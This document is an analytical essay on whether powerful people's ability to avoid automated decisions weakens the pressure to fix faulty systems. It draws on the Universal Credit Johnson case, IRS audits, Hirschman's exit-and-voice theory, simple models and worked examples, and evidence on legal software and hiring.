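# Elite Exit from Automated Decisions and the Loss of Pressure to Fix Them

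## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Governments, insurers, employers and online platforms leave many decisions about people to software. People with money, official position or good connections can often get a human to decide their case instead. The loss-of-pressure claim is that if the people whose complaints would carry most weight never face a faulty system, the institution running it has less reason to fix it, and the fault lasts longer for everyone else. The claim sounds plausible, but no known study tests all of it.

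The British case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2020) shows what is at stake. Danielle Johnson, a single mother about to start work as a school dinner lady, applied for Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit, on 31 August 2017. That date fixed the monthly period over which software would add up her earnings, which ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When a month ended on a weekend, the school paid her early, so two payments fell into one period and none into the next.

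This did not even out over time. Universal Credit at that time let a working parent earn a set amount each month (£192 for Johnson) without losing benefit, then withdrew 63p for every further pound. Over two ordinary months Johnson would lose 2 × 0.63 × (472 − 192), or about £353 of benefit. With both wages in one month she lost 0.63 × (944 − 192), or about £474, because she had no wage in the other month to use that month's allowance on. She never got the extra £121 back. In 2018 this happened four times to anyone with her dates, which fits Johnson's own figure of £500 a year. Nobody at the Jobcentre had warned her that the day of her application mattered.

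Dates matter to the wealthy too, who can legally reduce their tax by timing asset sales to get the most out of a tax-free allowance, according to the National Audit Office's *Collecting the right tax from wealthy individuals* (2025). HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, counts 850,000 people as wealthy, meaning they had an income above £200,000 or assets above £2 million in any of the last three years. About 73% of them have a tax agent to handle such matters, and HMRC often deals with the agent and has little contact with the client.

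### One rule, many errors

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly by itself. The software can be a simple rule, such as "add up the wages reported this month", or a trained model that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Universal Credit uses both. *Universal credit and automated decision making* describes how software took over the core work of determining eligibility, calculating payments and detecting fraud from officials. The word "mainly" is somewhat hard to define. European data protection law contains a right to a human decision, but according to *A Right to a Human Decision*, no jurisdiction has defined precisely what that right entails.

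A flaw in an automated system's design can harm many claimants at once, whereas an official who misreads a payslip harms one. In Johnson's case nobody misread anything. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* attributes the double counting to an arbitrary consequence of the system's design, which applied to everyone with a similar clash of dates, possibly 85,000 claimants by the court's estimate. False accusations can spread the same way. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* reports that Michigan's unemployment software accused more than 60,000 people of fraud over two years, and that the state's auditor general later found 93% of the accusations wrong.

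An institution can respond to such an error in two ways. An individual override corrects one person's case and leaves the system as it was. The benefits department told the court that it could fix the double counting by hand, at about an hour and a half per claimant, but that the fix would last only while the claimant kept the same job and payday. A systemic correction stops the error for everybody by changing or withdrawing the system. That came in October 2020, when a minister reported laying regulations that let the department move a wage into a different month, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. By April 2026, according to the minister Timms (2026) in *Universal Credit*, software was correcting most such cases automatically, and officials were handling the few that remained, which involved irregular pay.

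The people affected also have two options, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Exit means leaving a service for another provider or another way of being judged. Voice means trying to improve the service by complaint, appeal, lawsuit, vote or campaign. Johnson and three other single mothers used voice and won.

### How institutions find out

Claimants appeal and complain, auditors sample files, judges hear cases, journalists find victims, and voters occasionally punish a government. Some institutions also test their own software. These checks inform the institution of problems and put pressure on it to act. A claimant's letter mostly provides information, while an election provides almost only pressure, since a vote gives little indication of which rule to change. In Johnson's case, the department knew about the problem. Its own barrister accepted that the result was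 arbitrary and had no policy reason behind it, but the department defended it anyway.

Appeals sit closest to the errors, and a lot of errors never reach them. American states using algorithms have failed to tell people that a decision existed, or why it went against them, or how to appeal, according to work by the AI Now Institute reviewed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Universal Credit claimants manage their claims through an online account, yet the account has no dedicated function for requesting the department's internal review of a decision, as CPAG's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) points out. (CPAG is the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity whose lawyers acted for three of the four women.)

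Postal audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, show how common it can be for people not to reply. The IRS audits many low-paid workers by post, often over the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit paid through the tax system. Its staff manual, *Part 4. Examining Process*, describes software that can open, age and close some of these cases with "minimal to no" involvement by an examiner until the taxpayer replies. In the 2019 fiscal year, 35% of postal audits of low-income taxpayers closed with no reply. About 14% of the people who never replied may not have known of the audit, because the first letter came back undeliverable. Only 3% of those audited had professional help at the audit stage. These figures are from *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution*, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office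 inside the IRS that speaks up for taxpayers.

Some of the people who never answered were presumably not entitled to the money, but if nobody writes back, the agency can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. Refusal may also reduce later complaints. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) found that audited taxpayers were less likely than similar unaudited ones to claim the credit, or to file a return at all, in the following years. Those who do contest a refusal mostly get an override. Taxpayers filed about 24,700 Tax Court petitions arising from audits in 2019, over 70% of them after a postal audit. The court tried and decided about 1% of the 24,700, and 68% ended in a settlement of the individual bill.

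Audits and testing matter to the argument because they do not depend on anyone complaining. The British benefits department analysed its own fraud model for Universal Credit advances and found that it was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over for checks, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department admitting that the model was not working as effectively as expected.

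### The five steps

Spelled out, the loss-of-pressure claim is a chain:

1. Powerful people can avoid the automated system.
2. They do avoid it.
3. Had they stayed, they would have complained, and effectively.
4. Their complaints would have led to systemic correction.
5. Nothing else supplies the pressure that their absence removes.

The claim depends on all five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, and we treat the steps as independent (they are not quite), the chance that all five are true is about one in three. The steps can also be partly true, since the claim is only that elite exit makes correction rarer or slower.

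Rules, contracts and price lists mostly show whether powerful people can get out of automated decisions. The claimants in the Johnson case could not get out. One of them, Claire Woods, closed her claim to restart it on a better date, but found that the rules carried the old dates over unless she went more than six months without benefit. In principle, even the poorest claimant can reach a human, because the department tells people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a person to review it, according to the minister Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*. People with money can get a human at the start, before an error has harmed them.

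Showing that elites do leave automated systems requires records of use, ideally by income. Using a tax agent shouldn't be counted as exit, because the taxpayer is still inside HMRC's system and has paid someone more able to deal with it, which is a form of voice. Contrary to the claim, agents can even add to the pressure to fix the system. HMRC sends standard letters in bulk to people it thinks share a tax risk, including 60,300 to wealthy taxpayers in 2023–24. The National Audit Office records that agents' professional bodies objected that the letters were sometimes badly targeted, and that HMRC accepts it could do more to learn from these mailings.

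The claim assumes that powerful people who left the automated system would have complained if they had stayed, and that officials would have listened. Neither can be observed directly, because these people are no longer in the system. Surveys can compare how often richer and poorer users complain, and experiments can vary a complainant's apparent status to see how officials respond, but both provide only indirect evidence.

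The weakest step seems to be the one from complaint to systemic correction, because an institution will find an hour and a half to override the result for an influential person. CPAG's solicitor told the court about claimants who faced a separate cap on benefits because of the same payday fault. When they complained, the department arranged a workaround for them and left the calculation unchanged. The department estimated that the cheapest rebuild of its calculator would cost about £7.35 million, so an override is clearly the easier choice for a single complainant. For 85,000 complainants, one round of overrides would take 127,500 hours, and a rebuild becomes more reasonable. The number of complainants may therefore matter more than their rank. Case histories that follow a complaint through to a change could help settle the question, along with comparisons between systems that affected powerful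 people and systems that spared them. Evidence from schools and health services would also help, because people have been paying to leave those for much longer.

The claim assumes that nothing else would supply the pressure once elites leave. The Johnson case is a clear counterexample, because four women on low pay forced a systemic correction without help from rich fellow claimants. They did have a law firm, a charity and leading barristers, so the pressure still came from professionals, but ones acting for people who could not leave. The correction took two and a half years, from the first claims in April 2018 to the new regulations. Nobody knows whether a well-connected claimant with the same problem would have got it sooner.

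### Three ways of being outside

Discussions of elites and automation tend to group together people who are outside a system for different reasons. The phrase "analog privilege", from legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* (2024), covers several of these cases.

Some people pay to get around an automated decision, and only this is exit in the strict sense. The Nation reports that lawsuits in Minnesota and Kentucky allege insurers used AI to override doctors and refuse care to elderly patients. A patient with savings can pay for the care directly instead of appealing, which leaves the insurer with one fewer appeal.

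Others have an exemption that the institution chooses to grant without payment. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran a programme called cross-check that gave posts by a fraction of one percent of users up to four layers of human review, and left the posts up in the meantime. According to Lévesque (2024), in *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)*, Meta did not tell these users, so they could hardly complain about errors they didn't know they were being spared. Being assigned a named person is not always a favour, though. HMRC gives about 15,000 wealthy taxpayers their own manager because it considers their affairs complex or risky, and part of that manager's job is to look for underpaid tax.

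Some people were never in scope. A millionaire does not claim means-tested benefits, so the tax agent's client in the opening contrast was never on Universal Credit and had no complaint to take away from it. Scope does depend, though, on which part of the system one looks at. The wage figures behind Johnson's award came from the payroll data that employers send to HMRC for tax, which covers well-paid employees too. HMRC's guidance told employers who paid early to report the contractual payday, so that the tax came out right. Had employers followed it, some claimants (those whose contracts named the last day of the month, not the last working day) would never have had the problem. Only the poorer employees in that data also had a monthly benefit calculated from it.

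One borderline case is child-welfare software in the United States, which flags families who get mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Families who pay a private therapist do not appear in its data. But a family too rich for Medicaid would not have appeared there anyway, so it is unclear whether paying the therapist counts as buying a way out.

The possible remedies depend on why elites are outside the system. Where people buy their way out, a government could close or tax that route to bring them back in. They would then be stuck in a bad system until it improved, so this is worth doing only if their complaints would lead to more than overrides in their own cases. An exemption is easier to end, because the institution can abolish its own list, and the people on it would soon notice the errors. If the system never covered the powerful, there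 is no exit to close. A government could replace a means-tested benefit with a universal one, but that is a far larger change than fixing software. Otherwise the pressure has to come from lawyers for claimants, independent audits or compulsory testing.

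## Theories of why departure harms or helps those who stay

The best-known argument that people can harm a service by leaving it comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). In the 1960s, Hirschman tried to work out why the Nigerian state railways performed so badly. They were losing freight to trucks, including peanuts, a bulky crop that should have suited rail because it was grown some 800 miles from the ports. He concluded that competition from trucks, which should have pushed the railways to improve, was helping to keep them bad.

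Labaree, in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, explains this by the incentives of the railway's managers. The state owned the railway and kept funding it whether or not customers stayed, so losing a customer did the managers little harm, while one who stayed and complained was a nuisance. The most demanding customers were the first to switch to trucks, which left the managers with less freight to move, fewer complaints and about the same money.

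Hirschman noticed that a fall in quality can make the customers most likely to complain leave first, whereas economists expect a price rise to drive away those who barely wanted the goods. Customers who care most about quality lose most when it falls, and they are willing to pay more for a better alternative if one exists. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, they stay and complain.

Hirschman's main example was the public school. When it declines, the parents who care most about schooling, and have the money, move their children to private schools. These parents would have pressed the principal for improvements, so the school loses its most useful critics early, while it could still recover. An expensive private school in the same decline keeps its demanding parents for longer, since there is nowhere better to go.

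Paying for a human decision fits this pattern well, because the human decision is better and more expensive than the automated one. An exemption fits less well, because the institution chooses whom to exempt, and those people may not care about quality. But an institution that exempted people for their ability to cause trouble would remove its likely critics more efficiently than any price could.

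Hirschman called an institution in the railway's position a lazy monopoly. Its managers want a quiet life, so they prefer competition that takes away only the critics to no competition. They may even have "an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for people whose criticism is uncomfortable, according to a line from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* quoted in Washington Monthly. A follow-up article with the same title (Hirschman, 1980; first published in 1974) gives Cuba as an example. Fidel Castro wanted to allow very little dissent but, in Hirschman's reading, did not want an all-powerful secret police. Letting hundreds of thousands of discontented Cubans emigrate avoided the need for one, but Cuba lost many skilled workers.

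The same article cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, in which provinces with little emigration had a high socialist vote and militant labour, and provinces with a lot of emigration had neither. This pattern fits the idea that departures reduce protest, but the study's author traced both emigration and militancy to differences in land tenure, which weakens this evidence. The emigrants were also mostly poor, so the study provides little evidence about elites.

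Labaree uses Hirschman's scheme to sort institutions by what they respond to and by what their unhappy users do. A firm in a competitive market responds to lost sales, and its unhappy customers leave. A political body responds to complaints, which works well if its unhappy users complain. Problems arise when users don't react in the way the institution responds to. Customers of Comcast, an American cable company, find it hard to leave, so they complain and get stuck in a phone menu. Public schools respond to complaints, but their most demanding parents leave.

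Under this scheme, a benefits department is worse placed than a school because it saves money when claimants give up. An insurer that has already collected the premium is in much the same position when a patient pays for care directly, at least until the patient chooses next year's policy.

### Threats to leave, and having nowhere to go

Hirschman thought complaints often carried more weight when the institution knew that the person complaining could go elsewhere, so he did not want to lock everyone in. Political scientists have since turned this idea into a simple game-theoretic model that gives the exact conditions under which it holds.

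An institution takes something worth 1 from a user. The user can leave for an alternative worth E, put up with the loss and get 0, or complain, which lowers the user's payoff by c. If the user complains, the institution either gives the thing back or ignores the complaint, in which case the user can still leave. Keeping the user is worth L to the institution.

This can be solved by starting from the end. If E is below 0, an ignored user will stay anyway, so the institution keeps both the user and what it took. It has no reason to give way, and a user who can foresee this won't complain. If E is above 0, an ignored user will leave. The institution then gets 1 if it ignores the complaint and L if it gives way, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. The user complains only if winning (1 − c) is worth more to them than leaving without complaining (E).

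Complaint works when the complainer's alternative is good enough to make a threat to leave believable (E > 0), but not so good that leaving is less trouble than arguing (E < 1 − c), and when the organisation gains enough from keeping the complainer (L > 1). A rich patient who can see a specialist tomorrow at a price they will hardly notice has an E close to 1, and will leave without complaining. For a Universal Credit claimant, the more basic problem is L, because the department gains nothing from keeping a claimant and so has no reason to respond to a threat to leave.

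The game leaves out courts, elections and newspapers, which is a major omission. Danielle Johnson had no alternative and the department had no wish to keep her on its books, but she still won because judges could rule against it.

It also treats the user as one person acting alone. People who can't leave may organise, and Hirschman expected them to do so with unusual energy. He took the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972 as confirmation that people can gain power from having nowhere to go. Both candidates were the choice of members far from the centre, whereas a standard theory of elections implies that a party can ignore its most committed members, who have no other party to go to, and pursue voters in the middle. Both then lost in landslides, so this energy did not help their parties much. If Hirschman is right, the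 people who stay inside a bad automated system could become its most persistent critics, which would weaken the loss-of-pressure claim.

Together, these arguments suggest that those who remain may be worst off when only some people can leave. If nobody can leave, everybody has a reason to organise, and if everyone can leave and takes their money with them, the institution has to respond. When only some can leave, too few go to hurt the budget, but those who remain lose some of their best organisers. How much this harms them depends on whether they could have organised in the first place.

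Departures can strengthen protest. In 1989 East Germans fled in large numbers to West Germany while growing crowds demonstrated in the main cities, and the two together brought down the government. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) examines how exit and voice, which had mostly worked as alternatives in the country's forty-year history, came to reinforce each other. Some demonstrators answered the departures with the slogan "we're staying here", which activists in Leipzig later took to mean, among other things, that the authorities would not get rid of them. But everyone in East Germany could see that people were leaving, whereas when a patient quietly pays for a consultation, those left behind see nothing to react to.

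### What Hirschman revised

By 1974 Hirschman thought *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had been too timid about voice. The book had treated complaining as a chore that people avoid when they can, but the American students who protested in huge numbers after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University plainly did not see it that way. Hirschman concluded that taking part can be its own reward when the public interest is at stake. For example, customers who would switch brands if a food started to taste worse will protest if it turns out to be a health hazard.

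He saw the same thing among shareholders. The old Wall Street rule was to sell your shares if you disliked the management. When campaigners challenged General Motors over pollution and racial discrimination in 1970 and 1971, universities with large shareholdings generally decided to use their votes and to sell only as a last resort.

Elites who are safe from a bad system can still campaign against it, because leaving and complaining are separate choices. Software that wrongly accuses people of fraud looks more like a health hazard than a change of taste, so some people may well object to it even if it will never judge them. They will probably not object steadily, since Hirschman thought that people's interest in public causes comes in bursts.

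The article's other main addition concerns the provider's ignorance. Hirschman's case was day care for small children, a service that parents wanted before anybody knew how to do it well. A day-care centre learns almost nothing when a parent silently removes a child, but a parent who complains can explain what went wrong. The people running new automated systems often have similar gaps in their knowledge, and a good complaint may be the quickest way for them to discover an odd interaction between two rules. But when the institution already knows about a fault, as with the double-counted wages in Johnson's case, the extra information is worthless.

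Hirschman also conceded that leaving can be hard even for people with no loyalty to the institution, although he had mostly assumed otherwise in the book. If so, fewer people leave than the book implies, and more stay to argue.

Defenders of Britain's National Health Service had by then opposed extending its cheap medicines and laboratory tests to patients who used private doctors. They argued that the service needed the people most likely to leave, the "educated, vocal middle-class people", to stay and criticize it from within. Labaree suggests a gentler way to keep such people, by funding public schools so well that private schools offer little advantage.

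### When departure is itself the signal

Hirschman was arguing partly against Milton Friedman, the economist who proposed school vouchers, which give parents public money to spend at a school of their choice. Friedman thought that parents who could move their children would "express their views about schools directly" instead of having to use "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that stating a view is the direct way to express it.

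Friedman had a point about exit. A parent who withdraws a child does it for the child's sake, and the school loses income at once, without anyone having to write a letter or persuade the neighbours. Voice has a free-rider problem, which the economist Matthew Kahn raises in Washington Monthly. If a campaign succeeds, everybody benefits, including those who took no part, so in a large organisation each person is tempted to leave the work to someone else. Kahn points out that only about 20% of the electorate voted in the 2013 Los Angeles mayoral election. He also wants evidence that limiting people's choices would improve a service before anybody does it, which seems fair.

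Departures can only push an organization to fix a problem if money follows the person who leaves, which did not happen with the Nigerian railways. Managers must also be able to guess why people left, and the rival must not have the same problem. When rivals share a problem, Hirschman writes, customers switch back and forth between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers about as fast as it loses old ones, and none of them learns that anything is wrong. Insurers that licensed the same claims software would be in this position, because a patient who moved from one to another would meet the same error.

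Among automated decisions, the competitive argument looks strongest in hiring. Suppose the best applicants for a job refuse an automated interview and go to employers who will talk to them. The first employer now gets worse applicants and notices the difference. If it drops the software, the weaker applicants who had no other offers also get a human interview. Elite exit has then corrected the system without anyone complaining. This wouldn't work for a tax office, or for an employer with so many good applicants that losing some makes no difference. How much schools improve when they face competition has to be determined from records.

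### Voters who pay for a service they don't use

People who leave a public service usually go on paying for it through their taxes. That could make those who stay better off, as a little arithmetic shows. Let t be the tax rate that funds the service, Y the average income per household and n the share of households that use it. Then

spending per user = t × Y / n

If a tenth of households stop using a public service but keep paying tax, and the tax rate stays the same, spending per remaining user rises by 11%. But voters may change the rate, since those who left now have a reason to want it lower. If the rate falls by 5%, spending per remaining user is still about 6% higher than before. If it falls by 15%, spending per remaining user is about 6% lower. Spending per remaining user rises exactly when the tax rate falls by a smaller proportion than the number of users.

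Glomm and Ravikumar (1998), in *Opting out of publicly provided services*, modelled households with different incomes that vote on an income tax. The tax funds a service that is free to everyone, but any household can buy a private version instead. A household's preferences over tax rates can therefore have two peaks. With no tax, a fairly well-off family buys a private school place and is content. With a low tax, it is worse off because it also pays for a public school that it finds too poor to use. With a higher tax, the public school becomes good enough, and the family may be happier again because it saves the private fees. Above some level, the tax costs the family more than the school is worth to it. When enough voters have preferences like this, a majority may prefer rate A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no rate wins. Glomm and Ravikumar worked out conditions under which one does.

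Using a similar model, the economists Dennis Epple and Richard Romano found that rich and poor voters can together outvote those in the middle, who want a good public service. The rich want a low tax because they intend to use private schools, and the poor may want one too because they need the cash more than better schools.

de la Croix and Doepke (2009) reach a more cheerful result. In their model a larger private sector goes with better-funded public schools, measured by spending per pupil, as long as the poor carry equal weight in politics. The proviso is the important part. The loss-of-pressure claim is about people whose complaints carry unusual weight, and if their votes, donations and friendships carry unusual weight too, this reassurance no longer holds. Other models turn on other things. In that of Dotti (2019), greater income inequality raises public spending on education only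 if poorer parents' children gain more from extra schooling than richer parents' children do.

These theories measure a service by spending per user, which makes sense for schools, where more money per child can buy more of a teacher's time, but less sense for software. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users and £100,000 a year for improving its decisions, or £10 a user. A tenth of the users leave and voters trim the budget to £94,500, or £10.50 for each remaining user. If clerks make the decisions, each remaining user gets slightly more of a clerk's attention. If software makes them and needs a repair costing £98,000, the agency could afford it before the cut but not after. The cost of a repair hardly depends on how many people it will help, so the total budget matters more than spending per user. Those who stay can therefore lose even when spending per user rises, which the voting models count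 as a gain.

### Counting the complaints

Arithmetic also illustrates the claim's central mechanism. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong. A tenth of its users are influential and contest 40% of the errors made against them, while everyone else contests 5%.

| | Influential users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
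| Errors | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Complaints | 20 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Complaints per 1,000 decisions | 20 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

When the influential users leave, complaints fall by 47%, from 42.5 to 22.5, although the number of users falls by only 10%. The software is as bad as before, but a manager who watches the complaint rate will see it drop from 4.25 to 2.5 per thousand decisions and may think the software has improved.

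Whether the other 9,000 people lose anything when the influential users leave depends on how the institution handles complaints. Suppose it answers each one with an individual override and investigates no further. The other 9,000 then suffer 450 errors a year, and the institution corrects 22.5 of them, whether the influential users stay or leave. The 20 complaints lost when they leave would have helped only the people who made them.

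Suppose instead that each complaint has a 2% chance of leading someone to find the fault and remove it for everybody. The chance of a systemic correction within the year is then 58% with 42.5 complaints and 37% with 22.5. The number of complaints would matter much less if each had a 20% chance of success, since the fault would almost certainly be removed within the year either way, or a one in ten thousand chance, since it would almost certainly remain. Elite exit therefore does the most damage at institutions that do correct their systems, but usually only after many complaints.

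Influential users may be more persuasive as well as more likely to complain. If each of their complaints had a 10% chance of success while everyone else's stayed at 2%, their departure would cut the chance of a correction from 92% to 37%. This assumes that a tenth of users are influential, which is a large elite. If only 1% were, and contest rates stayed the same, their departure would reduce complaints from 26.75 to 24.75, a drop nobody would notice, so an elite that small matters only if each member has a great deal of influence.

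Enough overrides can make a permanent repair cheaper, as the example of the double-counted wages suggested. If each override costs £300 of staff time and the repair costs £25,000, the repair pays for itself in about two years at 42.5 complaints a year, and in nearly four at 22.5. The invented agency would see this saving only if it counted the cost of its staff's time, and many real agencies don't.

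### Why the institution may leave the error alone

Software changes Hirschman's argument because one correction can serve everybody. A pushy parent may get a child moved into the best teacher's class, but that takes the place from another child. Nobody loses out in this way when a programmer fixes a calculation. If an influential user's complaint reaches the programmer, it helps far more people than a complaint to a railway clerk could. The remaining users therefore lose more when influential users leave, provided that the influential users' complaints would have reached a programmer.

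The other difference is that the institution often bears little of the harm. A railway that loses a cargo has to deal with the cargo's owner. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, and the patient bears the loss. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe this as a conflict between an agent and the principal it works for, who can't easily see how well the agent is doing the job. They argue that public agencies, and private firms that decide matters such as jobs, housing and credit, are agents of the public in this sense. The public sees only the decisions, and can't tell whether an error was hard to avoid or someone chose the cheaper system. So the agent has a reason to spend less on accuracy than the public would want. They accept that markets reward accuracy to some extent, but the firm does not collect most of the benefit.

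They add that agents may spend too much on preventing errors that people are likely to notice and blame on them, and too little on preventing other errors, a point that bears closely on elites. When a court releases a defendant who then commits another crime, newspapers may report it. When it jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, hardly anyone hears about it, so a system designed to avoid blame will jail too many people.

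Errors against influential people are among the most noticeable. If these people remain subject to a system, an institution that fears blame has a reason to prevent such errors, and other users may benefit. But fear of blame can also be a reason to exempt influential people, since an exemption removes the embarrassing errors and costs far less than a better system. In this account, elite exit is partly a result of the institution's indifference to errors against everyone else, as well as a cause of it.

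Automation also shifts important choices to stages that are harder to complain about. Amazon built a hiring tool to reduce bias, but trained it on its own past hiring, which favoured men, and the tool learned to disadvantage women. A rejected woman could in principle have complained about a manager, but she would never have heard about the choice of training data that biased the tool. Secrecy makes this worse, because people can't object to a fault they don't know exists. Companies and agencies often say they need secrecy to stop people from cheating the system or rivals from copying it. Cofone and Strandburg think these reasons are sometimes sound, but that secrecy also helps anyone who wants to hide a bad system.

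An institution can, however, find errors without complaints, as the British benefits department did when it tested its own fraud model. It can also compare past decisions with later outcomes, and if it uses a trained model, it can usually estimate from test data how often the model goes wrong, and for whom. A school has no equally easy way to find out how many children it is failing. These checks weaken the claim's last step, that nothing else supplies the pressure to fix errors, but only if someone makes the institution act on what it finds.

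Measuring errors by group also matters because influential users may not suffer the same errors as everyone else, though the complaint table assumed they did. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall but right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another, which implies that the second group is about 22% of the total. If the 1,000 influential users are all in the well-served group and contest rates stay the same, they suffer 30 errors and make 12 complaints, while the other 9,000 users suffer about 974 errors and make about 49 complaints. When the influential users leave, complaints fall by a fifth, compared with almost half in the complaint table. The 12 lost complaints were about errors in the well-served group, where 3% of cases go wrong.

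## Observations of who gets a human decision and who gets an automated one

The influential users in the complaint table left by assumption. Whether influential people can avoid automated decisions, and whether they do, are questions of fact, though much of the writing about them is argument and anecdote. Lévesque defines analog privilege as "the unearned ability to bypass AI, and instead benefit from personalized human treatment". AI here means any system that makes predictions from data, and treatment covers decisions about jobs, parole or mortgages, as well as medical care and reaching a person on a helpline. The word "unearned" matters because someone with an unusual history, whom a model fits badly, may have good reason to ask for a human, and Lévesque does not object to that.

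Power can come from wealth, office or fame, and having one does not guarantee having the others. Someone may be rich enough that no welfare agency ever scores them for risk, but still get ordinary automated moderation on Facebook because they are not famous enough for a programme like Meta's cross-check.

Avoiding software is only a privilege if the software is bad for you, so Lévesque sorts people's positions into four:

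| | Beneficial system | Detrimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Chose to join: power | Could not get out: vulnerability |
| Excluded | Could not get in: vulnerability | Chose to stay out: power |

Discussions of the digital divide usually concern the left-hand column of the table, where the worry is that poor people can't get something useful. Analog privilege is the bottom right-hand cell. Lévesque's example for the top left cell is facial recognition that speeds approved travellers through border checks. This service began as a perk for airlines' most frequent fliers and is now open to anyone who passes a background check and pays $100.

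The loss-of-pressure claim depends on whether powerful people escape a system's errors, which is slightly different from whether the system is beneficial or detrimental to them. A fraud detector that never makes a mistake still harms fraudsters, but a fraudster who evades it takes away no complaint that could help fix it. A beneficial system can also be faulty: Universal Credit's software pays people money they need, but it double-counted Danielle Johnson's wages.

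Lévesque also has a different reason for worrying about analog privilege, which is that it makes people feel that elites live by other rules, feeding resentment and polarisation and weakening social cohesion. Lévesque does not argue in the article's introduction or conclusion that faulty systems stay faulty because elites are absent. The closest point is a remark Lévesque quotes from the technology writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks companies try out bad technology on prisoners, children and migrants first because, if they started with people who have money and connections, "They'll complain and your idea will tank."

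Doctorow agrees with the loss-of-pressure claim that complaints from influential people can end a bad system. But he expects the technology to eventually spread up to those people, so in his account they complain late, when the system may be harder to remove. Lévesque also observes that systems built to detect wrongdoing yield little information about rich people who never appear in their data. Elite absence causes this loss of information, but the missing information is about the conduct of the rich and would not reveal errors made against the poor.

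### Lawyers and legal software

Legal help is one of Lévesque's two main case studies. In some American states, more than 80% of poor people in disputes over matters such as eviction, debt and child custody have no lawyer. In Washington, D.C., 95% of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10% of tenants. These figures show that money buys human help, but they don't measure how many of the tenants without a lawyer use software.

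The rest of the case study is a forecast. On Lévesque's five-level scale of automation, software assists a lawyer at the lower three levels, and gives the advice and writes the documents itself at the top two. Lévesque expects most people to end up with software from the top two levels, while wealthy litigants keep human lawyers who use AI for background research.

An invented lawsuit illustrates what the poorer litigant might lose. Someone slips on black ice on a badly lit staircase and sues. Software that predicts from past cases might suggest a sensible settlement for a typical fall. But this plaintiff was leaving a dentist's office in stilettos, still dizzy from the anaesthetic. The other side could argue that the plaintiff was partly to blame, and the dentist might be worth suing as well. A client with no legal training wouldn't know that the dentist mattered.

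Lévesque's evidence that software would miss such things is dated. Part of it is an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, how to get a sofa onto a roof without a ladder or crane. GPT-3 suggested cutting the bottom off the sofa so that it would fit through the window. Models have improved greatly since then, and the gap between software and an ordinary lawyer may now be small for routine cases. Lévesque accepts that even poor legal software is better than no help.

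The forecast is also about advice, while the loss-of-pressure claim is about decisions. A rich litigant with a lawyer and a poor one with an app face the same human judge under the same rules. The rich litigant has bought a stronger voice without leaving the system, much as a wealthy taxpayer with an agent has.

Lévesque's account of the customers of legal software gives the claim some support. Lévesque quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale, who points out that anyone can tell from a mirror whether a suit fits, but the average person can't easily tell whether legal advice was good. Customers who do notice an error often can't sue together, because the contracts of OpenAI and of DoNotPay, a service that contests parking tickets, rule out class actions. A wealthy customer could pay a lawyer to check the software's work and would then be more likely to catch its errors.

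### Headhunters and résumé filters

Lévesque thinks candidates for top jobs "likely" come through headhunters and personal contacts, while software sorts everyone else's résumés and sometimes rejects them on technicalities. Some figures exist on this, but they are hard to reconcile.

Estimates of how many employers use such software vary widely. In a 2026 survey by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, 27% reported using AI in recruiting. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 human resources employees, puts the figure for hiring decisions at 73%. In the same survey, 65% said that AI rejects some applicants before a person looks at them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). MyPerfectResume sells help with writing résumés, so it has some interest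 in alarming job-hunters, and I would trust neither of its figures very far.

SHRM also found that 2% or fewer use AI in "C-suite and board relations". This category covers the work that human resources departments do for executives and directors, and may have nothing to do with how employers hire them, so the figure may not show that executives are spared automated decisions.

The most useful source for comparing richer and poorer workers is *Hunting for talent* (Black, Hasan and Koning, 2020), which surveyed 13,680 working-age Americans on how their current employer first came to hire them. About 44% had found an advertisement and applied, 35% had been referred by an existing employee, and 17.8% had first been approached by a recruiter, either from the employer (12.5%) or from a headhunting firm (5.3%).

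Recruiters had approached 20.8% of workers with graduate or professional degrees and 16.0% of those without a college degree. The gap is statistically significant but only about five percentage points. For higher-income workers, Black and colleagues put the share at 20.3% in the abstract of their draft and 23% in its introduction. Either way, more than three-quarters of them got their jobs some other way. Place seems to matter more than education, since recruiters had approached over a quarter of workers in Silicon Valley but only 14.5% in Rochester.

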